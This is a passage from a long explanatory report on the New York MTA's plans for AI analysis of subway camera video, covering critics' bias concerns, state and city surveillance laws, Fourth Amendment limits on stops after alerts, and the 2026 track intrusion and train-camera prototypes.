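Will Owen, communications director of S.T.O.P., said that any AI software claiming to flag unusual behavior was "pure pseudoscience" and disproportionately targeted disabled riders and people of color (S.T.O.P., 2026).

The first part goes too far as a statement about all such software. Transit staff in Paris confirmed most of the alerts about people in forbidden areas, and even the small models tested by Benschop and colleagues recognized most fights. Anomaly detection also finds rare things, as it is supposed to. The charge is much fairer if it refers to recognizing from someone's movements that they are about to commit a crime. Neither Kemper nor the MTA pointed to any test in which software had done this in a transit system. "Unproven" would be more careful than "pseudoscience," but an agency that uses the phrase "predictive prevention" should be able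 to say what it is based on.

The claim about disabled riders is strongest against anomaly detection, because the method flags movements that the software hasn't learned to treat as ordinary. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 riders use a cane or walker, and that the software flags half of them but only one in 1,000 of everyone else. It flags 500 people from the first group and 99 from the second. That is only about 0.6% of all riders, but 83% of the alerts involve the 1% who use a cane or walker. Engineers can reduce the problem by adding more video of people with canes and walkers to the training data, but they have to think of each group beforehand. Action detectors are less prone to this problem, though one could still misclassify an unsteady walk as drunkenness or the start of a fall.

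The evidence on race supports a concern more than Owen's flat statement. The 2026 studies found effects that varied by model and situation, and the MTA had not chosen any software, so nobody could measure its bias. Albert Fox Cahn, then S.T.O.P.'s executive director, also warned in April 2025 that the software might treat dancing or talking with one's hands as a threat. This is plausible because the detectors for raised arms in London and for weapons in Cannes both reacted to harmless gestures.

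Among the critics, Greco said the MTA should not be "so cavalier," which does not rule out a careful trial. S.T.O.P. wanted the agency to stop exploring the technology altogether and said it had no right to treat riders like guinea pigs. Much of that objection is about the harm the software's mistakes could do to riders. The MTA could avoid that harm in a first test by running the software on recorded video and sending the alerts only to evaluators, who would count the errors for each group of riders. Nobody would be stopped or questioned because of the test. It would not entirely satisfy S.T.O.P., because riders still would not have agreed to the use of their images, but it would show whether the software was accurate enough to be worth debating.

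## Rules on faces, police access and automated decisions

The laws New York had passed by December 2026 would do little to control an MTA system that looks for weapons, bags or unusual behavior. The city regulates police surveillance tools, but the MTA is not a city agency. The state bans using facial recognition to enforce fares, but this project has a different purpose. The state also twice passed a rule requiring people to review automated decisions, but repealed it both times before it took effect. Once an alert reaches a police officer, the main limits come from constitutional law.

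### The city's POST Act

In 2020 the New York City Council passed the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, which requires the NYPD to publish a policy for each surveillance tool. The policy must explain what the tool can do, who may use it, how the police keep the data and whether the tool could affect some groups more than others. The department must post a draft at least 90 days before it starts using a new tool, and the public has 45 days to comment. The council also ordered yearly audits of these policies. The act does not give anyone the power to veto a tool.

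The New York City Council's *police department transparency in the use of surveillance technology* (2025) tightened the act, generally requiring the NYPD to name each product and its manufacturer and list the outside bodies that can get the data. The department revised its camera policy on February 4, 2026 to comply, according to the NYPD's *Closed-Circuit Television (CCTV) Systems* (2026).

The act covers only technology "operated by or at the direction of the department," meaning the NYPD. It doesn't cover software that MTA staff run on MTA cameras, or the MTA's own police force.

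The act would apply if the NYPD ran its own analytics on video from the MTA. It might also apply if the NYPD told the MTA which behaviors to look for, since the MTA would then arguably be acting at the department's direction. It probably wouldn't apply if the police only received alerts.

The council can't fix this by adding the MTA to the act. Under state law, "no municipality or political subdivision" has jurisdiction over the MTA's facilities, activities or operations, and local laws that conflict with the MTA's rules don't apply to it, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Authorities Law Section 1266*. The council could require the NYPD to disclose more about what it does with MTA video, but only the state or federal government could impose similar duties on the MTA.

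Outsiders can request records about what the MTA's cameras do under the state's Freedom of Information Law, but the process can be slow. S.T.O.P. filed such a request, then sued the agency in 2020 for records about alleged facial recognition at the Times Square station, according to Biometric Update's *New York MTA sued over alleged use of biometric surveillance tech*.

### The 2024 ban on facial recognition for fares

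In 2024 the state legislature amended the law on New York City Transit's powers to restrict the agency's use of biometric technology, which identifies people by their bodies. The agency "shall not use, or arrange for the use, of biometric identifying technology," including facial recognition, to enforce fare rules, according to the New York State Senate's *General powers of the authority* (2025). A similar clause binds outside contractors that process fare violations, according to the New York State Senate's *1209 A*.

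Zohran Mamdani, then a state assemblymember, said the measure was meant to protect New Yorkers' privacy, according to Techdirt's *New York's Transit Authority Banned From Using Facial Recognition Tech*. He was broadly worried about surveillance in public places, but the legislature passed a narrow ban that still allows the agency to use facial recognition to look for a robbery suspect or identify someone whose behavior the software has flagged.

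The ban also wouldn't stop the agency from tracking a fare evader without biometrics. Software can often match a rider across cameras by a red coat and a large backpack, and the section doesn't define "biometric identifying technology" in a way that clearly includes clothes. Staff could recognize repeat evaders by eye, as London's inspectors were supposed to do after TfL unblurred the evaders' faces.

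### The LOADinG Act

The Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government (LOADinG) Act came closest to regulating the MTA's project. Its original version covered any state "public authority," which includes the MTA, and any software that would "automate, support, or replace human decision-making." It would almost certainly have covered camera alerts, even with a person making the final decision.

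The New York State Assembly's *A. 433*, the bill that first cut the act back, shows the deleted text in brackets. That text would have barred agencies from using or buying such software for anything with a "material impact on the rights, civil liberties, safety or welfare" of an individual unless the software had "continued and operational meaningful human review." The reviewers would have needed training, an understanding of the software's limitations and the authority to change its decisions.

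This would have legally required the MTA to use AI the way it described, as a tool for human decision-makers, but it wouldn't have guaranteed good results. Human reviewers in Baltimore County correctly canceled the alert about the chip bag, but the police came anyway.

The Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act* traces what happened to the rule:

| Governor signed | Effect on human review |
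|---|---|
| December 2024 | Required, starting in December 2025 |
| February 2025 | Repealed |
| December 2025 | Partly restored, starting in December 2026 |
| February 2026 | Repealed |

Rules requiring agencies to assess a system's impact before using it were enacted and repealed at the same times. The governor and legislative leaders negotiated both repeals in private, so the reasons for them are not fully on record. The official reason for the 2025 changes was that some provisions were unnecessarily burdensome.

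The restored version became law a week after the MTA issued its request. It would have applied to "a public authority, commission or public benefit corporation" from December 12, 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025). The negotiated repeal is the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026). Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored the original act, introduced the repeal on January 8, the day the MTA's plan became news, but nothing suggests that the two were connected.

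Two surviving parts could still matter to the MTA. One is a public inventory of the state's AI systems, which covers computer vision and law enforcement uses, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 103-E*. Camera alerts are therefore the kind of system it is meant to list. But only a "state agency" has to report, and the definition in Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 101* (2024) lists departments, boards, commissions and similar bodies without mentioning public authorities. The legislature did mention public authorities in the LOADinG Act's own definition, which suggests that the inventory leaves the MTA out.

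New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) reports that the state's technology office had not clarified whether the MTA must take part in the state's AI inventory. The first inventory listed 19 programs from only 13 of roughly 100 agencies, and the state police were not among those agencies. Even if the MTA did report a system, the office could withhold details for security reasons.

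The other surviving part protects jobs. Until July 2028, using AI may not result in the "transfer of existing duties and functions currently performed by employees" of the state or its public authorities to an AI system. The Manhattan Institute, which favors more automation in government, argues that this bars AI from almost any task that civil servants now do. It had found no formal disputes under the law, so nobody knows how strictly a court would read it.

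The act protects camera operators from the software more than it protects riders. On a strict reading, the MTA could violate it by having software take over feeds that employees watch now. Using software on feeds that nobody watches would be less risky, because it wouldn't transfer an existing duty.

### Facial recognition and police access to the video

In April 2025 Kemper said that the predictive tools the MTA was exploring would not use facial recognition, as Fox-Sowell reported. The assurance is plausible, but Kemper was describing software that the agency hadn't chosen, and the MTA did not include the assurance in its December request. The agency was also testing facial recognition on drivers and passengers at some bridges and tunnels in 2018, according to Biometric Update's *New York transit authority facial recognition deployment rolls out amid criticism*.

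Even if the MTA keeps the promise, it covers only the MTA's software. Once police have the video, they can search it for faces separately:

1. An officer picks a frame in which the person's face is clear.
2. Software crops the face and turns it into a list of numbers, much as a tracker does with a suitcase.
3. It compares this list with those from a collection of stored photos, such as arrest photos.
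4. It returns the closest matches, and someone decides whether any of them is the same person.

This works on ordinary recordings, so the camera doesn't need special equipment. The MTA doesn't have to know about the search. The MTA's 30-day limit on keeping video wouldn't necessarily prevent a later search, because the police may keep their copy for longer.

Image quality limits facial identification. With the wide-angle camera from the earlier gun example, a face 15 centimeters wide is about 14 pixels across at ten meters, usually too few to identify a stranger. At two meters it is about 72 pixels across, which is much more usable. A rider on the far side of a platform may be unrecognizable, but they probably passed closer to another camera on the way in.

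The matches can also be wrong. If software mistakes one stranger in 100,000 for the person in the frame, a search of one million photos will return about ten wrong people, whether or not the collection includes the right person. Under the NYPD's policy, reproduced in the NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022), a match is an investigative lead, and police need further evidence before making an arrest.

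AI alerts would make these searches easier even without facial recognition in the MTA's system. An officer would otherwise have to look through hours of video to find the right few seconds. An alert would direct the officer to those seconds and give a reason to be interested in the person.

Amnesty International found in 2021 that the NYPD could run facial recognition on images from more than 15,000 cameras in Manhattan, Brooklyn and the Bronx, according to Martine. Amnesty's volunteers counted cameras at street intersections, so this figure is separate from the MTA's count of its own 15,000 cameras in subway stations. It doesn't show how much subway video the police can search.

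Police access to MTA video has grown since then. In April 2026 the MTA listed "enhanced video sharing with our law enforcement partners" among its recent accomplishments. It didn't name the partners or say whether they get live feeds, recordings on request or both. It also didn't mention any conditions on facial recognition.

The POST Act would cover the NYPD's facial recognition software, but it wouldn't prohibit a search of MTA video. The 2025 amendment also requires the NYPD to record when it gives surveillance data to federal immigration agencies, with an exception for some criminal task forces. That requirement applies to data "collected by the department," so it is unclear whether video that the MTA collected and then shared would count.

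A transit agency and the police can make different choices about facial recognition, as they did in London. TfL didn't use it in its station trial, but the British Transport Police began using it live in Underground stations in August 2026, according to *While Cutting Buses for the Poor, KCATA Signed a Secret Deal* (Sorrell, 2026). France addressed this problem with a law banning facial recognition in its experiment. The MTA could get some of the same protection from a written agreement that police won't run face searches on video from its alerts except for specified serious crimes. A court order could still override the agreement.

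A vendor's contract can also determine how riders' data is used. Sorrell obtained a three-year agreement that Kansas City's bus agency signed with SafeSpace Global in July 2025. It allowed the company to create face profiles of riders, capture video and audio, and train its algorithms on data with identifying details removed. The agreement was set to renew automatically, and neither side could announce it without the other's consent. The agency had no policy on riders' biometric data. The agency says the pilot never launched because state funding fell through, but the contract remained in force.

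An MTA contract could bar the vendor from training its products on riders' images or adding facial recognition through a software update, and require it to delete all footage after the trial. The MTA should settle these terms before it hands over any video, because riders' images are hard to remove from a model already trained on them.

### What an officer can do after an alert

Filming people in a public place is generally not a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches and seizures. The MTA therefore doesn't need a warrant to run software on its platform video. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's phone location records, but said it was not calling conventional security cameras into question. A system that used faces to reconstruct a rider's trips over several weeks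 would be harder to defend, because it would reveal much the same information as the phone records.

An officer who gets an alert can always go to the platform and look, but stopping someone requires reasonable suspicion, a standard from *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). The officer must be able to point to specific facts, not just a hunch, suggesting that the person has committed a crime or is about to. To pat the person down, the officer must also reasonably suspect that they are armed and dangerous. An arrest requires probable cause, which is a higher standard.

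New York's courts are stricter. Under *People v. De Bour* (1976), an officer needs an objective, credible reason even to approach someone and ask for basic information, and a founded suspicion of crime to ask accusatory questions.

Whether an alert meets these standards depends mostly on what it reports. If a reviewer has confirmed that a clip shows a rider holding a handgun, police would very likely have grounds for a stop, since few people may legally carry a gun in the subway. An alert that someone is behaving unusually would very likely not be enough. In *Brown v. Texas* (1979), police stopped a man in an alley because he "looked suspicious" and they hadn't seen him there before. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled the stop unconstitutional. If software gave a rider an "anomaly score" of 12, that wouldn't be evidence of a crime either.

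An unreviewed gun alert is the difficult case. The nearest precedents point in different directions:

- In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop had a gun. He did, but the Supreme Court held that the search was illegal because police had no reason to think the caller was reliable. The justices left open whether a report of a bomb would need as much support.
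- In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Court allowed police to rely on a trained dog's reaction to drugs. If a dog has done well in controlled tests, its alert can generally justify a search, unless the defendant shows a reason to doubt it.
- In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld a traffic stop that followed an alert from a gunshot detector. But it also relied on emergency calls, the early hour and the fact that the car was coming from the direction of the shots.

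A prosecutor would compare the software to the dog, and a defense lawyer would compare it to the anonymous caller. The comparison with the dog works only if the software has been properly tested, so the MTA has a legal as well as a practical reason to measure precision. Courts have never set a minimum percentage for reasonable suspicion, but they would probably find it hard to accept the previous section's hypothetical attack predictor, since fewer than one in 200 of the people it flagged was an attacker.

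Under *United States v. Hensley* (1985), an officer can stop someone based on another department's bulletin only if whoever issued the bulletin had reasonable suspicion. If an MTA reviewer sees an ambiguous dark object and the dispatcher reports "a man with a gun," a stop based on that report may be illegal even if the officer acted in good faith. The MTA could reduce this risk by sending officers the image and the reviewer's level of confidence.

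These rules give limited help to a rider who has done nothing wrong. The usual remedy for an illegal search is that prosecutors can't use what police found. If police found only a bag of chips, there is no evidence to exclude, and the rider would have to sue.

### Why police can search bags without suspicion

Police can search some subway riders without suspicion. After the London bombings of July 2005, the NYPD began inspecting bags for explosives at some stations. Several riders sued, and in *MacWade v. Kelly* (2006) a federal appeals court upheld the program.

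The court accepted that riders have a full right to privacy in their bags. It ruled for the city under the "special needs" doctrine, which allows some searches without suspicion when their main purpose is something other than ordinary law enforcement. The court weighed the purpose of these searches, preventing a bombing, against the intrusion, which it found minimal. Police posted notices, searched only containers that could hold explosives and usually finished within seconds. They chose people by a fixed rule, such as every tenth rider, and anyone could refuse by leaving the subway.

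The MTA could use the decision to argue that preventing a subway bombing is an unusually strong reason for security measures, and that a camera is less intrusive than a bag search. The argument would be most helpful for unattended items, where police want to examine the object before they do anything to a person.

The decision gives much less support for stopping people because of behavior alerts. The fixed rule mattered because it kept officers from singling anyone out, which is what an alert does. A rider whom police detain after an alert also can't decline and leave. If the purpose is to catch people who commit assaults or robberies, the special needs argument mostly fails. The Supreme Court had already struck down drug checkpoints in *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000) because their main purpose was ordinary crime control.

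### The November 2026 hearing

On November 30, 2026, two committees of the State Assembly held a joint hearing in Manhattan on how police use AI. Raymond Tierney, the Suffolk County district attorney, testified that AI can help investigators sort through information but that prosecutors should remain responsible for decisions, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *Police use of AI in New York* (2026). Defense lawyers pressed legislators on how much information police can collect and who can see it.

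Tyler Nims, who leads the state attorney general's police misconduct office, proposed in written testimony that agencies disclose their AI tools and publish policies on using them. His proposal resembles a statewide version of the city's POST Act. It could cover the MTA's police force, which the city's act doesn't, but it would not cover the MTA's cameras if the legislature wrote the law only for police and civilian staff ran the software.

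Two pending bills would restrict related data, but neither would regulate AI analysis of platform video. One, still in committee at the time of the hearing, would limit how government agencies share license plate data and generally make them delete it within 48 hours. The other, the New York State Assembly's *New York Assembly Bill A07900* (2025), would stop the MTA from disclosing individual riders' fare payments. Legislators could write a similar bill to restrict the MTA's video data directly. Bills that don't pass by the end of 2026 expire with the legislative session, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them in January 2027.

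## 2026: the narrower tests that followed

As of December 6, 2026, a year after the MTA asked how AI could analyze its camera video, there was no public sign that the agency had released any responses, begun a trial, issued an RFP or signed a contract.

This silence is better evidence against a large purchase than against a small test. A contract above $1 million needs a board vote, which leaves a record, but a vendor could demonstrate its software for free without any public notice. The MTA's *C&D Contracting* (2026) listed no contract for AI video analytics among the open solicitations of the agency's construction arm, MTA Construction and Development, on September 3, 2026, but it probably wouldn't have included one, since vendors sent their responses to MTA headquarters.

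The MTA could still be pursuing the idea after a year without news. In early 2022, its construction arm asked firms about detecting people on the tracks, but it did not advertise a contract until April 2026.

The MTA's security staff hinted at their plans that same month in a short camera update for the board's safety committee. One of the next steps was to "assess possible predictive tools and technologies to improve worker and passenger safety." The wording was tentative, although the MTA had received vendors' responses more than three months earlier. The slides didn't mention the request, weapons or unattended bags, and the accomplishments they listed were mostly about cameras, such as a $3.6 million federal grant for movable ones. The update was a regular item in the MTA's *2026 Safety/Security Committee Work Plan* (2026), so it probably didn't reflect a new decision.

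The AI camera projects that the MTA did put out to bid in 2026 are mainly about keeping trains from hitting people.

### The track intrusion prototype

Route Fifty reported 1,297 unauthorized entries onto the tracks in 2025, up 22% from 1,062 in 2019. These include cases where people fall, jump, are pushed or climb down for a dropped phone. There were 491 entries from January to April 2026, slightly fewer than the 505 in the same months of 2025. People and debris on the tracks caused about 6% of subway delays in 2025.

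On April 10, 2026, the construction arm advertised its contract for a prototype at two stations, with a price of $10 million to $50 million and a term of two years. Much of that money would presumably pay for development, so the cost per station reveals little about the price of a system for the whole subway. The MTA wants the prototype to:

- detect a person, object or animal that enters the track area or is about to, and recognize whether it is an accidental fall, a deliberate entry, a dropped object or an unusual crowd movement near the edge;
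- detect "pre-intrusion behaviors" on both empty and crowded platforms, including leaning over the tracks, erratic movements, overcrowding and sudden displacement of people;
- send alerts with images, which staff can confirm, escalate, downgrade or clear;
- use live data on where trains are;
- keep detecting, alerting and recording at the station if it loses its connection to the central equipment;
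- assess its own performance and learn from how staff respond to its alerts;
- work despite heat, dust, water, vibration and changing light.

Some of these requirements address problems that have already come up. In France, SNCF's software had trouble distinguishing an arriving train from the forbidden area around it, and data on train positions would make that easier. The ability to work without a central connection, another requirement, would have been useful in April 2022, when three Brooklyn stations lost their live video at once.

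Improving the software with staff feedback is difficult. If a station agent clears an alert because a "person" on the tracks was a garbage bag, engineers can add that image to the training data with the right label. But staff respond only to what the software flags, so their feedback doesn't cover the people it missed. The labels can also be unreliable. London's supervisors rarely pressed the "invalid" button, even for a detector so poor that TfL switched it off.

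A system that keeps learning is also hard to test, because a false alarm rate measured in March may no longer apply in June. The MTA could freeze the software during each measurement and allow updates in between.

### From the laboratory to two stations

The winning firm will first have to demonstrate the system in a laboratory, then install it at one underground and one elevated station for controlled field tests. After the tests, it must remove its equipment from the track area and give the MTA specifications the agency can reuse in later solicitations. The MTA could then invite other firms to compete for a larger system. This is much more cautious than the 2005 plan, under which the MTA hired Lockheed to build everything while Lockheed was still testing video software.

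The MTA chose the bidders in two steps. Firms first submitted their qualifications, which the agency judged mainly on the proposed team, then on the technical approach, experience and past performance. Past performance included any terminations for default. The construction arm then invited proposals from four teams, according to the MTA's *E32521, Design-Build Services for Track Intrusion Detection Systems (TIDS) at Two Stations* (2026):

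- Hitachi Rail STS USA;
- RL Controls;
- Siemens Mobility, with Garg Consulting Engineers;
- TAP Electrical Contracting Services, with STV.

The teams toured the two sites on September 17: Bowery, on the J and Z lines in Manhattan, and East 180th Street, on the 2 and 5 lines in the Bronx. Bowery is fairly quiet by Manhattan standards, so the winner may need to stage a crowd there to show that the software works on a packed platform.

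Proposals were due on November 9. Jamie Torres-Springer, the president of MTA Construction and Development, had told The City Reporter that the agency aimed to award the contract by the end of 2026. There was no news of an award by December 6.

The MTA also told bidders that schedule would be "a major determinative element" in its choice. That is a slightly odd priority when the agency is paying for a prototype to find out whether the technology works. A firm that promises to finish quickly may leave itself little time to fix problems in the stations.

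### Why the earlier tests failed

New York City Transit tested seven kinds of track intrusion system from 2014 to 2019, according to the MTA's *Request for Information for Track Intrusion Detection Systems*. Most combined cameras with another sensor, such as lasers, thermal imaging or microwaves. The systems detected only people and objects that entered the tracks from the platform, not, for example, someone walking in from a tunnel.

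Torres-Springer said the technology could identify an intrusion but not "in a precise-enough way that we could manage how we respond to it." He didn't explain what was imprecise.

A laser scanner sweeps a beam across the track area and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits. It works in the dark and detects a new object almost immediately, but it records only a few points on each object. If the scanner takes a reading every quarter of a degree, the readings are 4.4 centimeters apart at ten meters, so an object 30 centimeters wide gets about seven of them. At 50 meters it gets one or two. This is enough to show that something is there, but not whether it is a child or a backpack.

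Other sensors have different weaknesses. A thermal camera can distinguish a warm body from a cold bag, but less easily on a summer day when the station is nearly as warm as skin. Microwaves pass through smoke and dust but show shape poorly. An AI model could use the camera image to identify what these sensors can't, which is presumably why Torres-Springer thinks the MTA "should be able to do much better" now.

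False alarms were also a problem. In its 2022 request, the construction arm asked whether these technologies had become more reliable and less prone to them. It didn't disclose how many false alarms any of the seven systems had raised, so it is hard to judge how much better the new prototype has to be.

That request was more demanding than the one about video analytics. Firms had until February 11, 2022, to respond, according to Progressive Railroading. The MTA asked where they had installed their systems and whether anyone had tested them independently, and it requested the test reports. It also set measurable criteria, such as triggering an alarm for any object more than 12 inches across and detecting an obstacle 600 feet ahead, the length of a typical platform. The MTA could have followed this example in December 2025, when it asked about weapons and behavior without requesting any test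 results.

### The time available to stop a train

For most of the tasks in the video request, a person can check an alert before anyone acts on it, but there is much less time to check when somebody is on the tracks.

Say a train enters a station at 13 meters per second (about 29 miles per hour). The software and the train operator together take two seconds to react, and the brakes then slow the train by 1.3 meters per second every second. These are rough values, not the MTA's. The train travels 26 meters before braking and 65 while braking, or 91 meters in all. Without braking, it would cover that distance in seven seconds, so an alert can prevent a collision only if the person falls at least seven seconds before the train would reach them.

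If a reviewer in a control center takes ten seconds to confirm the alert first, the stopping distance grows to 221 meters, which is longer than the platform. The person would have to fall at least 17 seconds ahead of the train for it to stop in time. The MTA will probably have to send some alerts straight to train operators and let staff clear them afterward.

This also explains why the MTA wants to detect people who are only "about to enter." Detecting someone leaning far over the edge may give the system several extra seconds. But people often lean out to see whether a train is coming. At Willesden Green, TfL's software recorded 2,194 cases in a year of someone standing beyond the yellow line for over 30 seconds. The same rate at all 472 New York stations would mean about 2,800 alerts a day. Train operators couldn't brake for every alert, but an automatic announcement asking people to step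 back would be cheap and mostly harmless.

Mistaken alerts about people on the tracks cause more harm. If each station produced one a day, 472 trains would slow or stop unnecessarily each day, compared with three or four real intrusions. Sudden braking can also injure standing passengers. For half of the alerts to be correct, each station could have only about three false alarms a year.

Celeste Kirkland, safety director of Transport Workers Union Local 100, raised this problem with The City Reporter. She asked how the MTA would handle false positives and connect the system to its existing equipment, and listed leaks, smoke, poor lighting, curved stations and crowded platforms as conditions the system would face. She also doubted that anyone would want a train to stop because a sensor detected a rat. A size limit like the 12-inch one from 2022 would exclude most rats, but not every animal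 or piece of trash. On Vancouver's driverless SkyTrain, birds and debris sometimes trigger the detectors, and workers must inspect the area before service resumes.

Kirkland's objections are mostly about engineering, and a field test is a good way to answer them. Lisa Daglian, who directs the official riders' advisory committee to the MTA, welcomed the test for that reason.

### How much two stations can show

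The prototype will encounter very few real intrusions. The 1,297 entries in 2025 average fewer than three per station, so two average stations would have five or six in a year. If there were five and the system detected them all, its true recall could still be as low as 55%, because a system with 55% recall has about a 5% chance of detecting all five.

The MTA can get a much better estimate by staging intrusions with mannequins and objects when no trains are running. If the system detected all of 59 staged intrusions, the agency could be 95% confident that the system's recall under those conditions was at least 95%. To reflect the conditions Kirkland described, the tests would have to include crowds, bad lighting and people partly hidden behind columns.

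Ordinary operation is the right test for false alarms. If both stations ran the system for six months without a false alarm, the MTA could be 95% confident that the true rate was below three per station per year. A six-month test fits into a two-year contract unless the laboratory stage uses up most of the time.

As in France, each new station would also need its own setup, and two stations can't include every combination of curves, columns and lighting.

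### Cameras on the front of a train

In October 2026 the MTA published documents for another test, of a camera system mounted on the front of a subway car. Khalifeh reported on November 13 that the agency planned to spend $5 million to $10 million. The system must detect people and objects ahead and alert the train operator, and it should also be able to track erratic movement by passengers at the platform edge. The MTA will have the equipment removed after the test while it decides whether to use the system more widely. The agency eventually wants the technology across its subway fleet.

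A train-mounted camera is better suited to protecting track workers than the track intrusion prototype because it covers every station and tunnel on its route, while the prototype covers only the station where it is installed. In September 2026 a train struck and killed a construction flagger in the Bronx, according to CBS News' *MTA construction flagger struck by train* (2026). Flaggers protect work crews by signaling to approaching trains. But crews are routinely on the tracks, so many alerts would be about workers the operator already knew were there. If these alerts came too often, operators might start to ignore them.

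The camera's main limitation is that it can't see around a curve. If the operator can see only 50 meters ahead, the camera can't see any farther. With the braking figures above, the train would still hit someone 50 meters away at about 10 meters per second instead of 13. Equipment in the station could have sent a warning while the train was still in the tunnel, so the two systems would work well together. Neither could help someone who is pushed directly in front of a train.

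The camera also films people on the platform only briefly, since a train takes less than half a minute to pull into a station. The software could detect a passenger stumbling toward the edge, but not that the same person had been pacing for ten minutes. This limits what behavior can count as "erratic", which is probably a good thing.

### Other AI in the transit system

The MTA also uses AI for tasks that involve less judgment about people. In 2025 it put Google Pixel phones on some A line cars to collect data that AI could check for track defects, according to Martine. It has since sought to make this monitoring continuous, to supplement its usual inspections, according to Crichlow. The agency is also testing AI-enabled fare gates. *MTA Fare Gate Pilot Reduces Fare Evasion by 35%* (Roman, 2026) reported that evasion fell by 35% at the 20 stations with new gates and that the agency plans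 to install them at 20 more. Much of that reduction may come from the gates being harder to jump over or squeeze through, not from the AI. In September 2026 the MTA asked firms about new ways to inform riders in stations, which could include AI-powered alerts, according to *The MTA is actually looking at using those screens for more than advertising* (Donnelly, 2026).

### Comparing the projects with the video request

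The two track projects are much more specific than the December 2025 request:

| | Video analytics request | Track intrusion prototype | Train-mounted cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Subway cars and buses, possibly stations | Two stations | Front of a subway car |
| What to detect | Weapons, unattended items, unsafe or unusual behavior | People, objects and animals on the tracks or about to enter them | People and objects ahead of the train |
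| Who gets the alert | Not specified | Train operators, station staff, control center | Train operator |
| Budget | None | $10 million to $50 million | $5 million to $10 million |
| Judgments about behavior | "Unusual," "anomalous" | "Erratic movements," leaning, overcrowding | "Erratic movement" at the platform edge |

The most important difference is that everyone can agree on whether a person is on the tracks. The MTA can therefore measure errors without experts first defining the event, and the obvious response is to stop the train. Neither advantage applied to the "unusual" behavior in the MTA's video request.

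The track projects still involve some of the same judgment. In the public notice for the prototype, the MTA didn't define "erratic," and it counted experience with "predictive analysis of human behaviors" in a bidder's favor. It also gave no role to the behavioral scientists who were supposed to guide the video project. A blind passenger following the textured strip along the platform edge could easily trigger an alert, though the likely result would be an announcement or a slower train, not a police stop. But the MTA wants the system to produce still images and video of "pre-intrusion events," and the notice sets no limit on how long anyone can keep them.

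William Owen of S.T.O.P. told The City Reporter that any tool that could be used for surveillance needs transparency and reporting. He also objected that the MTA was testing unproven AI "instead of real infrastructure and safety improvements." That objection is only partly fair, because the MTA has also been installing platform barriers and planned to have them at close to 200 stations by the end of 2026. His point about transparency is stronger. The MTA never published the false alarm rates from its 2014 to 2019 tests, and the public notice for the new prototype contains neither an accuracy target nor a commitment to release the results.
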